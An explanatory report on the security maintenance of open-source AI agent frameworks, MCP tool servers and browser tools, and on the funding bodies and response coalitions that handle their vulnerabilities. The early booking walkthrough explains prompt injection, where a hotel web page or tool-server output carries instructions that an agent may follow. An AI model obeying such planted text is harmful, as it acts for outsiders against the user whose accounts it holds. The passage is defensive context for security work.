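# Who maintains security for open-source AI agent frameworks and browser tools

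## What agent frameworks and browser tools are, and who maintains them

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, call online services and use web pages to finish a task. The model by itself only takes in and produces text. An agent framework is software that connects the model to tools, memory and other programs. Agents often also use a browser tool, which lets them open, read and operate web pages. Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code. Each project's maintainers, who can accept changes and publish releases, are responsible for keeping it secure. Some are volunteers, and others are paid by a start-up, a foundation or a large technology company. Quite a few are paid by one organisation to work on another's project.

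Most of these projects are less than three years old. The institutions that record and number software flaws are much older (the main numbering scheme dates from 1999). Their founders designed them for ordinary programs, where a bug in one version is fixed in the next. Whether they suit agents depends partly on how the parts of agent software fit together.

### One booking, layer by layer

Suppose a traveller needs to book a train and a hotel for a conference. A model without tools lists the steps and leaves the user to carry them out, according to *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that houses several agent projects. With OpenClaw, a free assistant that runs on the user's own devices, the traveller sends a message on WhatsApp or Telegram and the software does the booking. OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, manages conversations, tools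 and the connections to chat services.

The Gateway sends the request to a language model, along with a list of available tools. The model might run on a supplier's servers or on the traveller's own machine. It replies in text, which may include a request to look up the conference dates in a calendar, but it cannot access the calendar or anything else directly. Its weakness is that it cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. If a hotel's web page contains a sentence addressed to agents, the model might follow it. In this attack, called prompt injection, an outsider places instructions where an agent will read and follow them. Model suppliers can make it rarer through training, but nobody has a patch that eliminates it.

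The agent framework turns the model's requests into actions. To do this, it stores the keys to the traveller's model account, the chat logins and a memory of earlier conversations. In OpenClaw's main session, tools run directly on the host computer unless the owner sets up sandboxing, which confines a program to part of the machine. A flaw that lets a stranger give the framework orders can therefore let them do roughly what the traveller could do at the keyboard.

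To reach the calendar, the framework calls a tool server, a small program that gives agents access to one outside service. Most tool servers follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The calendar server holds a credential for the traveller's account, so a flaw in the server exposes the account. The server also returns text to the model, and that text can carry a prompt injection.

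The train company has no tool server, so the agent has to use the website as a person would. OpenClaw can control Chrome, Brave, Edge or another browser of the same family, partly through Playwright, Microsoft's open-source library for automating browsers. By default, the agent gets its own browser profile. The user can also attach it to a signed-in Chrome session, which gives it access to every account open there, such as email or a bank account. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that this mode "can act as you" and advises using a dedicated profile. But a booking usually requires a login and a payment card, so the agent still needs some sensitive access. According to the same page, OpenClaw blocks visits to private network addresses by default, but redirects, the first request from a pop-up window and some background traffic can get past the block, and full prevention requires controls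 outside the browser.

Browser tools rely on a browser engine, which turns a site's code into a working page. Because the engine runs code from strangers, a flaw in it can let a hostile page break into other tabs or the computer itself. Google leads development of Chromium, the engine in all the browsers just named, and releases fixes often. An ordinary desktop browser updates itself, but a copy installed on a server for automation may not.

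The operating system limits which files, programs and network connections the software running on it can access. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted user per gateway, preferably with a separate operating-system account or machine for each. If several people can message the same agent, they share its authority. A flaw in the operating system can remove the last barrier, but an account with too many permissions can allow much of the same damage without such a flaw.

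So the booking depends on code from the OpenClaw Foundation, a model supplier, whoever wrote the calendar server, Microsoft, Google and the maker of the operating system. Playwright is called a dependency of OpenClaw because it is separate software that OpenClaw needs to run. It is also upstream of OpenClaw, meaning closer to where the code originates, while everyone who builds on or runs the code is downstream. A company can be both, as Microsoft is: it supplies Playwright to OpenClaw and has built a product for businesses, Microsoft Scout, on top of OpenClaw.

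### Four kinds of owner

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that by 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), 81,000 copies made by other developers and more than 80,000 recorded changes, and ranks it as the fastest-growing project in the code-hosting site's history. OpenClaw now belongs to the OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit that gives the software away under the permissive MIT licence. Donations fund the Foundation and pay for the project's first full-time team, which has six engineers and four people in operations. OpenClaw names the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. Companies also donate services, such as computing time for tests.

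The Foundation wants to be neutral ground for every AI lab and compares itself to Switzerland. But Steinberger, who the Foundation says "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", joined OpenAI in 2026 and leads a team there that works on shared product improvements. OpenAI has promised to keep the project open and independent. For now, users have to rely on that promise and the licence.

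In its April release instructions, OpenClaw (2026) required approval from a named group of release managers before any new version could go to npm, the public registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. OpenClaw wrote the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which may prepare a release but must ask a human before publishing it. Under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, write access to the code still does not include the right to approve a release.

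In an automatically compiled activity report for 11 May, OpenClaw (2026) listed 45 people with access to the project, 28 of them active that day. At least three had a release role and at least six a security role. Three of those six worked for Atlassian, Tencent and NVIDIA, so other companies were paying for a good part of the project's security staff. The coding was much more concentrated, with Steinberger and one Foundation engineer making 689 of the day's 737 recorded changes. That count covers a single day and doesn't measure review or security work, but it suggests that very few people may write most of the code.

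Browser Use also began over a weekend, and its founders turned it into a company. In *We Raised $17M to Build the Future of Web for Agents*, co-founder Gregor Zunic describes building a prototype in four days and then raising a round led by the venture firm Felicis. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry lists Browser Use Inc. as the legal owner and dates its cloud service to January 2025. The company, rather than a foundation, develops the free Python library and publishes its releases. It earns its money from hosting, charging $0.02 for each hour that a browser runs on its machines, or $14.40 for a 30-day month of continuous use. Its profit probably comes from network traffic, model usage and custom contracts for large customers, which cost extra.

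Investors see a large market in hosting browsers for agents. Dina (2026), in *KERNEL raises a $60M Series B at a $600M valuation*, reported on 1 December that another company in this business had raised money on those terms. The model is awkward for security because the hosted service and the free library are separate products. A company has a commercial reason to protect customers who pay by the hour. People who run the library on their own machines benefit from the same engineers, but they pay nothing and have no contract.

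Microsoft is the large vendor of the four. Its Agent Framework merges two earlier projects, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, which now receive security patches and bug fixes but no new features. Microsoft presents version 1.0 as ready for production, with stable interfaces and a commitment to long-term support, and distributes it through NuGet and PyPI, the registries for .NET and Python. Outsiders can propose changes, but Microsoft controls what goes into the packages. The framework is free because it leads developers to a paid product. An April guide (Microsoft, 2026) makes building with it on a developer's own machine the first step toward Foundry, the company's commercial platform for running agents. Microsoft also owns Playwright. Unlike a weekend project, both can send vulnerability reports to the Microsoft Security Response Center, a permanent team that long predates agents.

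No single company now owns MCP, the standard that the calendar server followed. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up together. The foundation started with MCP and two other projects, Block's agent goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). At the time, Model Context Protocol (2025) reported more than 97 million downloads a month of its development kits and 10,000 active servers. The foundation's governing board controls the budget and admits members and projects, but MCP's own maintainers still make the technical decisions.

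Those maintainers form a hierarchy. Under the present rules of the Model Context Protocol, the project is legally a series of LF Projects, LLC, a Linux Foundation company. Its two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision, appoint and remove the core maintainers (currently six besides themselves), and administer all of the project's infrastructure. Only they can propose a change to the rules, which then needs the approval of two-thirds of the core maintainers and of LF Projects. In April 2026, Delimarsky became a lead maintainer and Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services became a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Ordinary maintainers look after single components, such as the development kit for one programming language. They can merge changes there and take part in releases, according to the project's contributor ladder.

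MCP maintainer seats belong to individuals, and no company has a reserved one. But the four maintainers on stage for the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) worked for Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. MCP sells nothing, so it depends on what such companies give the foundation and on the working hours they let their employees spend on the project. It is more neutral in its budget and legal home than in who employs its maintainers. It also matters for security that the maintainers look after only the specification and the development kits. Each of the thousands of servers built with them is the responsibility of whoever wrote it.

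### How a flaw normally travels

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the framework that handled the booking. The convention is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately so that a fix can be ready before the flaw becomes public. The stack has so many owners that finding the right one takes work. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* directs reporters to the repository that contains the problem and gives an email address for unclear cases. It lists eight things a report should include, among them steps to reproduce the flaw, a demonstration of its impact and advice on the repair. Reports that lack these get lower priority, which OpenClaw attributes to the volume of findings from AI-driven scanners.

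A maintainer with a security role then confirms the report by reproducing the behaviour, judging its severity and deciding whether it is a flaw at all. That last decision is harder for agents than for most software, because agents are meant to run commands and read private data. OpenClaw, for instance, does not support sharing one gateway among people who distrust each other. A researcher who shows that one such person can read another's files has probably found a setup the project never promised to protect.

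If the report proves valid, the maintainer and the researcher agree on an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret while somebody prepares a fix. GitHub provides private copies of a project's code for this purpose. The fix may come from a maintainer, the researcher or an engineer at a company that uses the software, and ideally a second person reviews it. Someone must also decide who else may know about the flaw during the embargo. Unlike most users, Tencent has a direct channel for vulnerability news between its security team and OpenClaw, to which it assigns full-time maintainers.

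Next, someone with publishing rights releases a corrected version to the package registry. OpenClaw never replaces a published version, so each fix gets a new version number, and it normally goes to testers before everyone else. Besides the regular release line, the project maintains one slower line, from the last completed month. Anyone running an older version has to upgrade to get the fix.

The maintainer publishes an advisory with the release or after it, telling users what was wrong and which versions are affected. On GitHub, this is a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), which has its own number. It may also have a CVE identifier, the unique public number for one known vulnerability under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign these identifiers within an agreed scope, can issue one. Microsoft is a CNA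 for its own products. GitHub is also a CNA, and it can assign a number to a vulnerability in an open-source project on its site when the maintainer requests one. The CNA often reserves the number during the embargo so that the advisory and identifier appear together.

The CVE record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where staff at the US standards agency NIST add severity and product details. Companies usually check these records with scanners, programs that compare installed software with the NVD, GitHub's advisories or another database and raise an alert when a version matches. If the record is missing or names the wrong product, the scanner generally raises no alert. If attackers have already used the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA can add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV). The catalog sets repair deadlines for federal agencies, and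 many private companies also use it to decide what to fix first.

The last step is installing the new version. Unless the software updates itself, the user or whoever runs the user's computers has to do this, because the maintainers can't. Until then, the traveller's assistant still has the flaw, and attackers can use the published advisory to find it.

All of these steps take someone's time, and there are four main proposals for organizing the work. The bodies that already handle open-source security could cover agents as well, if funders gave them more money. Industry and government could jointly pay for response teams of specialists who would receive, check and help fix reports for many projects. A third proposal would make the companies that sell the tools or build products on them legally responsible for the work, since they earn the revenue and employ the engineers. The fourth is to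 write new reporting rules for agents, because a prompt injection may not have a faulty version that a report can name or a corrected version that users can install.

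## The case for funding the open-source security bodies that already exist

The case for funding the existing bodies rests on the claim that "AI does not change the fundamentals of open source security" (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026). Staff of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation group that writes security guidance and builds shared tools, made this claim in May with a colleague from a sister foundation, in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*. By fundamentals they mean giving software as few permissions as it needs, exposing little of it to outsiders, coordinated disclosure, and looking for flaws before attackers do. AI has changed the speed of attacks, reports and fixes, and how quickly people expect maintainers to respond.

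If Aniszczyk and colleagues are right, maintainers mainly lack time and tools, and money can buy both. They estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to review one vulnerability report. People using AI scanners can send dozens of reports at once, and those using the same scanner often report the same flaw. Aniszczyk and colleagues ask projects to publish a threat model, which states what the software is meant to protect against, and researchers to send a proposed patch with each report. AI tools could also sort reports and merge duplicates, but many maintainers can't afford them, so Aniszczyk and colleagues want funders to pay for them.

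The existing bodies also have a head start over any new organisation, which would have to start from nothing. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation supports Erlang, Elixir and related programming languages. According to its *Defending our ecosystem against AI threats* (2026), the Foundation's security chief, Jonatan Männchen, began building its vulnerability procedures in January 2025. When AI began finding serious flaws in the languages' packages in April 2026, the Foundation already had its own CVE Numbering Authority.

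Past flaws in AI software mostly fit the claim. In late 2024, the security firm Ada Logics began an audit of 25 popular open-source AI projects. Korczynski and Korczynski, who wrote up the results, found that 13 of the projects had published CVEs in the previous two years, all for traditional types of flaws. But the auditors found 10 AI-specific flaws after only four hours of code review per project, so the older record may partly reflect where people had looked.

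Josh Aas, a co-founder of the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, takes a different view, writing in July that for vulnerabilities "almost everything is different now" (Aas, 2026). A dispute over Cowboy, an Erlang web server, shows how speed can change disclosure rules. Its maintainer uploaded some security fixes so that automated tests could run on them, without describing the flaws. In Nine Nines' *Security strategy in the age of AI*, he complains that the Erlang foundation published the CVEs immediately. The foundation reasoned that anyone can now use AI to spot a security fix in public code, so the flaws were no longer secret. On that reasoning, an embargo ends when the fix becomes visible, even if users have no release to install. The advice about permissions and exposure seems to hold up well, but coordinated disclosure, which OpenSSF's paper counts among the fundamentals, needs new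 rules.

### What the bodies offer

OpenSSF's 117 member organisations fund its work. Anyone can read its guides, take its courses or join one of its 10 working groups, on subjects such as disclosure and the security of package registries. Qualifying projects also get free use of some commercial scanners. Projects owe OpenSSF nothing in return and can ignore its advice. OpenSSF gives out little money. In 2025, its technical council awarded about $660,000, all of it to OpenSSF's own initiatives (OpenSSF, 2026). In November, it added a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI (OpenSSF, 2026). But more guidance will not give teams more reviewers, and in a survey reported in the same announcement, 58% of teams said they ship code faster than security reviews can keep up.

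Larger sums come from Alpha-Omega, a grant fund within the Linux Foundation. Its backers are Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Citi, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), the fund has awarded more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, including $5.8 million to 14 projects in 2025. According to notes from an Alpha-Omega meeting, "Alpha" grants go to single points of high impact, such as large ecosystems, so a two-year-old agent framework has to compete with whole programming languages for one. "Omega" grants go to methods that many projects can use.

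An Alpha-Omega grant usually pays for a security engineer or an audit. The PHP Foundation (2026) received enough to pay one full-time engineer for six months. The new team has to find flaws across PHP software and help fix them without overwhelming maintainers. It also has to look for solutions where a project has no active maintainer. Wagar-Dirks's *Announcing the Node.js AI Security Engineer in Residence* describes a similar post for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. OpenClaw needs Node.js to run, so the grant helps OpenClaw too.

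On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers check and fix the growing number of flaws that automated tools report. AWS gave $2.5 million. Later in the year, the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many Java projects, used an Alpha-Omega grant to add an AI security engineer to its team. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the whole round would pay for about 60 engineers for one year. Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, wants to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects", far more than 60 engineers could help directly, so most would have to get it through shared tools.

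The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund gives smaller amounts directly to projects. GitHub launched it in November 2024, and the first two sessions took in 71 projects, according to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*. A third added 67, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026). GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* gives the terms of the fourth. Each project gets $10,000, with $6,000 paid during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and 12 months. Maintainers apply for a place, although GitHub invited OpenClaw. They must take part in the training and show security improvements. Fourteen companies and foundations, including Microsoft, Stripe and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, pay for the programme. Each project also receives $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud, according to GitHub's *Investing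 in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses public money to commission specific work on widely used software that is underfunded. Two of its contracts are for mature Java software. One, described in the Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening Open Source Security*, pays for build systems that automatically list every component in a piece of software. Under the other, Data In Motion is spending 12 months modernising OSGi, a long-established framework for building Java programs from modules (Göring, 2026, *Data In Motion to spearhead OSGi modernization*). The contractor has to deliver the agreed work, so the result is easier to check than the effect of a course.

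GitHub's private reporting is open to the most projects, because any public project on the site can turn it on for free. A researcher fills in a form that only the maintainers can see, and together they prepare the fix and the advisory. GitHub pays for the system but doesn't supply people to answer the reports, so that work still falls to the project's maintainers, who may be a single overworked person.

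### Agent projects that have received help

GitHub put 12 of the fund's 50 latest projects in its AI group. At least six of those 12 are for building agents or connecting agents to other software: OpenClaw, LangChain, Deep Agents, Nasiko, n8n-MCP and Serena. None of the 50 is a browser-automation tool. Some of the others help agents indirectly, such as Starlette, a web toolkit that MCP's Python development kit relies on.

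Alpha-Omega paid for the Ada Logics audit, whose 25 projects included AutoGPT, AgentGPT, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Flowise. The two programmes reached at least ten agent projects between them, counting LangChain once because it is on both lists. They gave very different kinds of help. The Ada Logics auditors chose the projects themselves, worked without consulting the maintainers and reported their findings privately.

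For OpenClaw, GitHub lists a new incident response plan, wider use of GitHub's security tools, a review of the project's automated workflows and better procedures for handling security problems. Josh Lehman, one of the maintainers, told GitHub the course had taught him what to ask his coding agents to do about security. These are real improvements, but mostly in plans and skills. GitHub gave no figures for how many flaws OpenClaw had before and after the course, or how quickly it fixed them.

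The audit has better data, though most of it describes the projects before they received any help. Of the 25 projects, 16 had no security policy, 20 had dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and 19 did not use static analysis, which checks code for flaws without running it. No project consistently had two other maintainers approve each change. The clearest improvement came in a single project, where the auditors set up fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input. This found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security. Repeating the audit on the same 25 projects would be a cheap way to check whether the rest have improved.

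### Six flaws in ash_ai

One small case shows several of these bodies working together on agent software. Ash is a framework for building applications in Elixir, and its ash_ai package lets those applications call language models and offer them tools. On 31 August 2026, the project disclosed six flaws in ash_ai, all of them fixed in version 1.0.0. Hex (2026), the package registry for Elixir and Erlang, lists them with these severity scores out of 10:

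| CVE identifier | What could happen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-77956 | A stranger could run code on the server | 8.9 |
| CVE-2026-81315 | A hostile web page could get past a check on MCP connections | 7.4 |
| CVE-2026-82564 | A caller could change or delete records it had not identified | 7.1 |
| CVE-2026-75760 | An error message could reveal credentials | 7.1 |
| CVE-2026-82579 | An agent could keep sending requests to a model without end | 6.0 |
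| CVE-2026-82580 | Error text could show internal details to chat users | 5.3 |

The worst flaw was a familiar kind of mistake in which the package treated text in a prompt as a template containing code. The server therefore ran any code that an outsider put in that text. This happened before the prompt reached any model. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation credits Peter Ullrich with finding the flaw, Zach Daniel of the Ash project with fixing it and Männchen with coordinating the work. It credits the same three people for their work on the leak of error text.

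Hex lists a GitHub advisory and a CVE identifier for each flaw. Its page shows that the package was last updated on 30 August, and the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *EEF-CVE-2026-77956* (2026) shows that the worst flaw was published at 00:56 UTC the next day. Users therefore had an updated version to install by the time they could read about the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-77956* (2026) gives that flaw the maximum score of 10.0 because it classifies the flaw as exploitable over a network, while Hex's entry lists it as requiring local access.

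Several organisations had funded or otherwise supported this work. An Alpha-Omega grant created Ullrich's role as a security engineer in residence at the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation. According to the foundation's roadmap, Ericsson, the ultrasonic-welding company Herrmann Ultraschall and the Elixir firm Dashbit supported its CVE authority. GitHub hosted the advisories. OpenSSF contributed indirectly through its disclosure guide, which the Ash project's security policy follows. Alpha-Omega had also paid for the first full outside audit of Hex, described in Meadows-Jönsson and Männchen's *Hex.pm Security Audit*.

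The case supports OpenSSF's argument. Even the endless loop, which an attacker triggers by influencing the model's output, affected a specific range of versions and could be fixed in ordinary code. Nobody needed a new institution or a new kind of record. But ash_ai was also well placed to get help. Männchen, posting on the Elixir forum as maennchen, explains that the foundation's CVE authority covers every package on Hex as a fallback. npm and PyPI, the registries that carry most agent frameworks, are far larger, and covering them as closely would take much more money.

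### Short grants and uncounted flaws

The Erlang foundation's experience is also the strongest evidence against relying on grants. It published one CVE in January 2026 and 80 in August, with the equivalent of 1.3 full-time staff. The August total works out to about three CVEs per full-time person every working day. By early September, the team had scanned 100 of the 1,000 most-used Hex packages and found vulnerabilities in nearly half of them. The Alpha-Omega grant behind this work "will only last a few months", and the foundation has warned its community that "no one is coming to save us" and told it to start paying.

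Finding flaws costs far less than checking and repairing them. In a forum post about a podcast episode, ancatrusca recounts that Ullrich began scanning with a $10 experiment using Anthropic's model Claude. Ullrich, who had no previous security experience, found a critical flaw in a widely used Elixir package in under half an hour. People can keep searching after a grant runs out because almost anyone can afford it, but checking and repair require salaries.

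Alpha-Omega replies that it never meant to pay forever. It calls itself a catalyst, and its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) said that institutions were beginning to follow its grants with their own security budgets and fundraising. The evidence since then is mixed. Erlang's corporate supporters paid for the CVE authority, but the foundation's roadmap marks seven of its 14 security tasks as needing more money, including handling vulnerabilities in Hex itself. Support can last longer than a few months. The Rust Foundation has run a security programme since 2022, largely with Alpha-Omega's money, according to its *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem*. But if Alpha-Omega is a catalyst, the programme should probably depend less on its money after four years.

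The GitHub fund is limited instead by the size of its awards. At $100 an hour, a $10,000 award buys 100 hours of an engineer's time. By OpenSSF's estimate, that is enough to review 12 to 100 vulnerability reports, with no time left to fix anything. GitHub presents the money as support for a year of training and contact with experts, and on those terms it may be good value, but it cannot replace a security employee. The fund also chose OpenClaw partly because it was growing so fast, and fast-growing projects tend to find other sponsors. A small tool server with a few thousand users may need the help more but is less likely to be invited.

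Funders also find it easier to measure activity than safety. For 2025, OpenSSF reported nearly 20,000 course enrolments, more than 60 audits and other engagements through Alpha-Omega, and 52 vulnerabilities fixed. AWS cites more concrete results from Alpha-Omega's grants that year: Node.js fixed two high-severity flaws, and the Python Software Foundation improved malware detection on PyPI. GitHub tries to address this problem by tying payments to verified improvements and checking on projects twice after the course. OpenSSF itself says success depends on whether maintainers can reduce risk and fix serious flaws faster.

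That is a good standard, but funders can't tell from a count of CVEs whether a project meets it. In the Ada Logics audit, 12 projects had no CVEs from the previous two years, and the auditors found no sign of earlier security work in any of them. A rising count may mean only that somebody has started looking for vulnerabilities. Funders would learn more from the time between a vulnerability report and the release that fixes it, measured before a grant and a year after it. GitHub could collect those figures at the two check-ins it already has.

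Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer who supports the March grants, said in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", and pointed to OpenSSF's capacity to help maintainers process reports. Alpha-Omega now pays for some of that labour directly. Woeste, in *Security Engineer in Residence (SEiR)*, describes a team of six full-time researchers at the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges security audits. They check reports for under-supported projects, discard those that are out of scope and work on fixes with the maintainers. Their backlog stood at about 450 reports. At one to eight hours each, six people would need between two and 15 weeks to review them, assuming no more arrived. Because the team works for many projects, Alpha-Omega is already paying for something close to the shared response teams that others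 want to build on a larger scale.

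## The case for shared response teams run by industry and government

On 25 June 2026, the Linux Foundation announced a much larger shared response team called Akrites. About 20 organisations founded it, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Citi and JPMorganChase. They gave their reasons in Akrites' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*.

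The signatories start from the speed of AI scanners, which can find in minutes the kind of serious flaw in a major project that once took an expert weeks. Banks, cloud companies and phone networks run many of the same libraries, so they scan the same code, find the same flaws and overwhelm the maintainer with the duplicate reports that OpenSSF also describes. The signatories also reason that each additional party that knows about a flaw makes a leak to attackers more likely. They propose to send their findings to one confidential team, which would give the maintainer a single confirmed report.

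Maintainers confirm that they receive many duplicate reports. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) recounts that in May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Grants alone would not solve this problem, because companies would keep sending duplicates even if a paid engineer could read them faster.

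In TFiR's interview *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours*, Christopher Robinson recalls that OpenSSF's community proposed an incident response team four or five years ago, but the problem did not seem pressing enough. Robinson is OpenSSF's chief technology officer and now holds the same post at Akrites. He also co-wrote the OpenSSF paper that says AI leaves the fundamentals of open-source security unchanged, so he evidently sees no conflict between funding the existing bodies and building a new one.

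### How Akrites plans to handle a report

If five companies find the same flaw in a library that OpenClaw depends on, each sends its report to Akrites' platform. The platform builds on VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020 to coordinate vulnerability reports. According to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, Akrites has added language models that look for duplicates and draft patches. Akrites' team merges the five reports and checks that the flaw is real.

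The team then works on a fix. Its director, Francis Perron (2026), wrote on the public mailing list oss-security that Akrites will not pass generic findings straight to projects. By default, it will have a patch ready before any disclosure, and it will try to involve the maintainers early in writing the patch. Bigger projects with their own reporting procedures can keep them.

The last step is to publish the fix and the warning together. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for their own users, already receive fixes early through a private list so they can prepare their packages. Perron wants to use channels like this "without re-inventing anything".

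Fixes go back to each project "on maintainers' terms", according to the Linux Foundation (2026), so the maintainer still decides whether to accept a patch. This protects the project's independence but limits how much work Akrites can take off maintainers. A volunteer who receives one good patch instead of five reports still has to understand and test the patch, then publish a release.

Members join at the Associate, General or Premier tier, pay dues set by tier, and lend one to 10 engineers. Twenty members would therefore supply 20 to 200 engineers, compared with the roughly 60 that the March grants could employ for a year. Robinson plans a core team of incident responders who can call on members' specialists, especially those who already know the affected project. He eventually wants staff in enough time zones to cover the whole day. Alpha-Omega is providing initial funding.

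By August, two months after the announcement, Robinson had received thousands of reports, and he estimated that 30% were duplicates. At OpenSSF's figure of one to eight hours per review, the duplicates in every 1,000 reports would take 300 to 2,400 hours to review. Removing them would be worthwhile, but 700 reports would remain, so most of the benefit to maintainers would have to come from discarding false reports and supplying patches. The 30% average may also understate duplication for the most popular libraries, because more companies scan them.

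Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September, after a security audit and a test in which experts from member companies would try to break in. It is unclear whether it opened on time or how many fixes it has delivered since. For now, the case for Akrites rests on its design and the problem it addresses, not on results. Robinson has promised to release the finished platform as open source, so other groups could run their own copies.

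### Athena, Lightwell and Gold Eagle

Akrites may compete or cooperate with several other groups, depending on how they divide the work. Chainguard, which sells hardened builds of open-source software, announced one of them in mid-June, the Athena coalition of about two dozen companies. Like Akrites, Athena merges duplicate reports, and it sends them to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

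Those totals average 40 findings and four patches per project. Duplicates, false alarms or a backlog could explain the gap, and it is unclear from the patch count how many maintainers accepted the patches. Even so, Athena could report figures in its first month, while Akrites was still testing its platform in its second month.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in May. Poireault puts its backing at $5 billion, about 400 times the March grants. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to help the company's business customers when the package versions they use are at risk. This matters because large companies often run old versions, and Akrites' promise about abandoned packages covers fixes to the latest version only.

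The White House launched Gold Eagle in July as a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and in the systems of American critical infrastructure companies. The cybersecurity agency CISA, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies are to take part. The White House says the programme uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests the agencies will have to staff it from their current budgets.

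| Scheme | Who receives reports | Who gets fixes first | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | A team at the Linux Foundation | Everyone at release, though infrastructure operators may get help sooner | Members, with starting money from Alpha-Omega |
| Athena | Chainguard and its partners | Users of Chainguard's hardened rebuilds | Probably Chainguard and its partners |
| Lightwell | Red Hat and IBM | Red Hat's business customers | Red Hat and IBM, and probably their customers |
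| Gold Eagle | A federal clearinghouse | Unclear | US government, possibly with private partners |

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is not a customer or member of any of these schemes, so they benefit only when a fix reaches the public version of the software. Akrites makes the clearest commitment to getting fixes into the public version, and it is the scheme most worth testing on agent software.

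### What the AI labs supply

Many of the reports come from programmes run by the AI labs. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. OpenAI followed with Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. Robinson says these programmes prompted the creation of Akrites, because participants began finding dozens to thousands of possible flaws in software that other people maintained. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had approached the company with flaws they had found this way and were not equipped to fix.

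The labs also help with repairs. As members of Akrites, Anthropic and OpenAI must each pay dues and provide at least one engineer. Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber work, says its Patch the Planet programme gives maintainers models and expert help to confirm flaws and finish fixes. Anthropic also scans open-source projects, and the maintainers of fribidi, a library for displaying right-to-left text, credited its scanner with finding several flaws that they fixed in a recent release, including one that let the program write outside its own memory.

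Repairs have so far lagged well behind discoveries. Varun Badhwar, head of the security company Endor Labs, said at the Akrites launch that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months. His company profits from this problem, but Athena's ratio of one patch to ten findings also suggests that repairs are lagging. The most useful figure for each lab's programme would be the number of flaws it helps fix for every 100 it reports.

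### Which packages count as critical

Akrites promises to protect "critical" open-source software, but it does not appear to have published a rule for which packages qualify. Its founders talk about the software used by banks, hospitals, power grids and phone networks. By that description, an agent framework would qualify once enough of these institutions depended on it, regardless of how popular it was with hobbyists.

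The Linux Foundation already uses a formula, OpenSSF's Criticality Score, to choose important outside software for its index of projects, according to the foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the index focuses on actively maintained software, so it would be a poor guide to the abandoned packages that most need a new maintainer.

Andrew Nesbitt, who builds the package database Ecosyste.ms, has a more promising method. *Weekend at Bernies* (Nesbitt, 2026) starts with the top packages in each of 16 package managers, ranked by a mix of downloads and the number of code repositories that depend on them. In May the list contained 8,606 packages from 5,874 repositories. Only 458 of those repositories publish to PyPI, where many agent tools are published.

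LangChain, a popular agent framework, would probably make the list. An older snapshot of Ecosyste.ms' *langchain* placed it in the top 0.1% of PyPI packages for downloads and dependent repositories, with 8.5 million downloads a month and 18,663 dependents. PyPI has more than 500,000 packages, so the top 0.1% includes at least 500.

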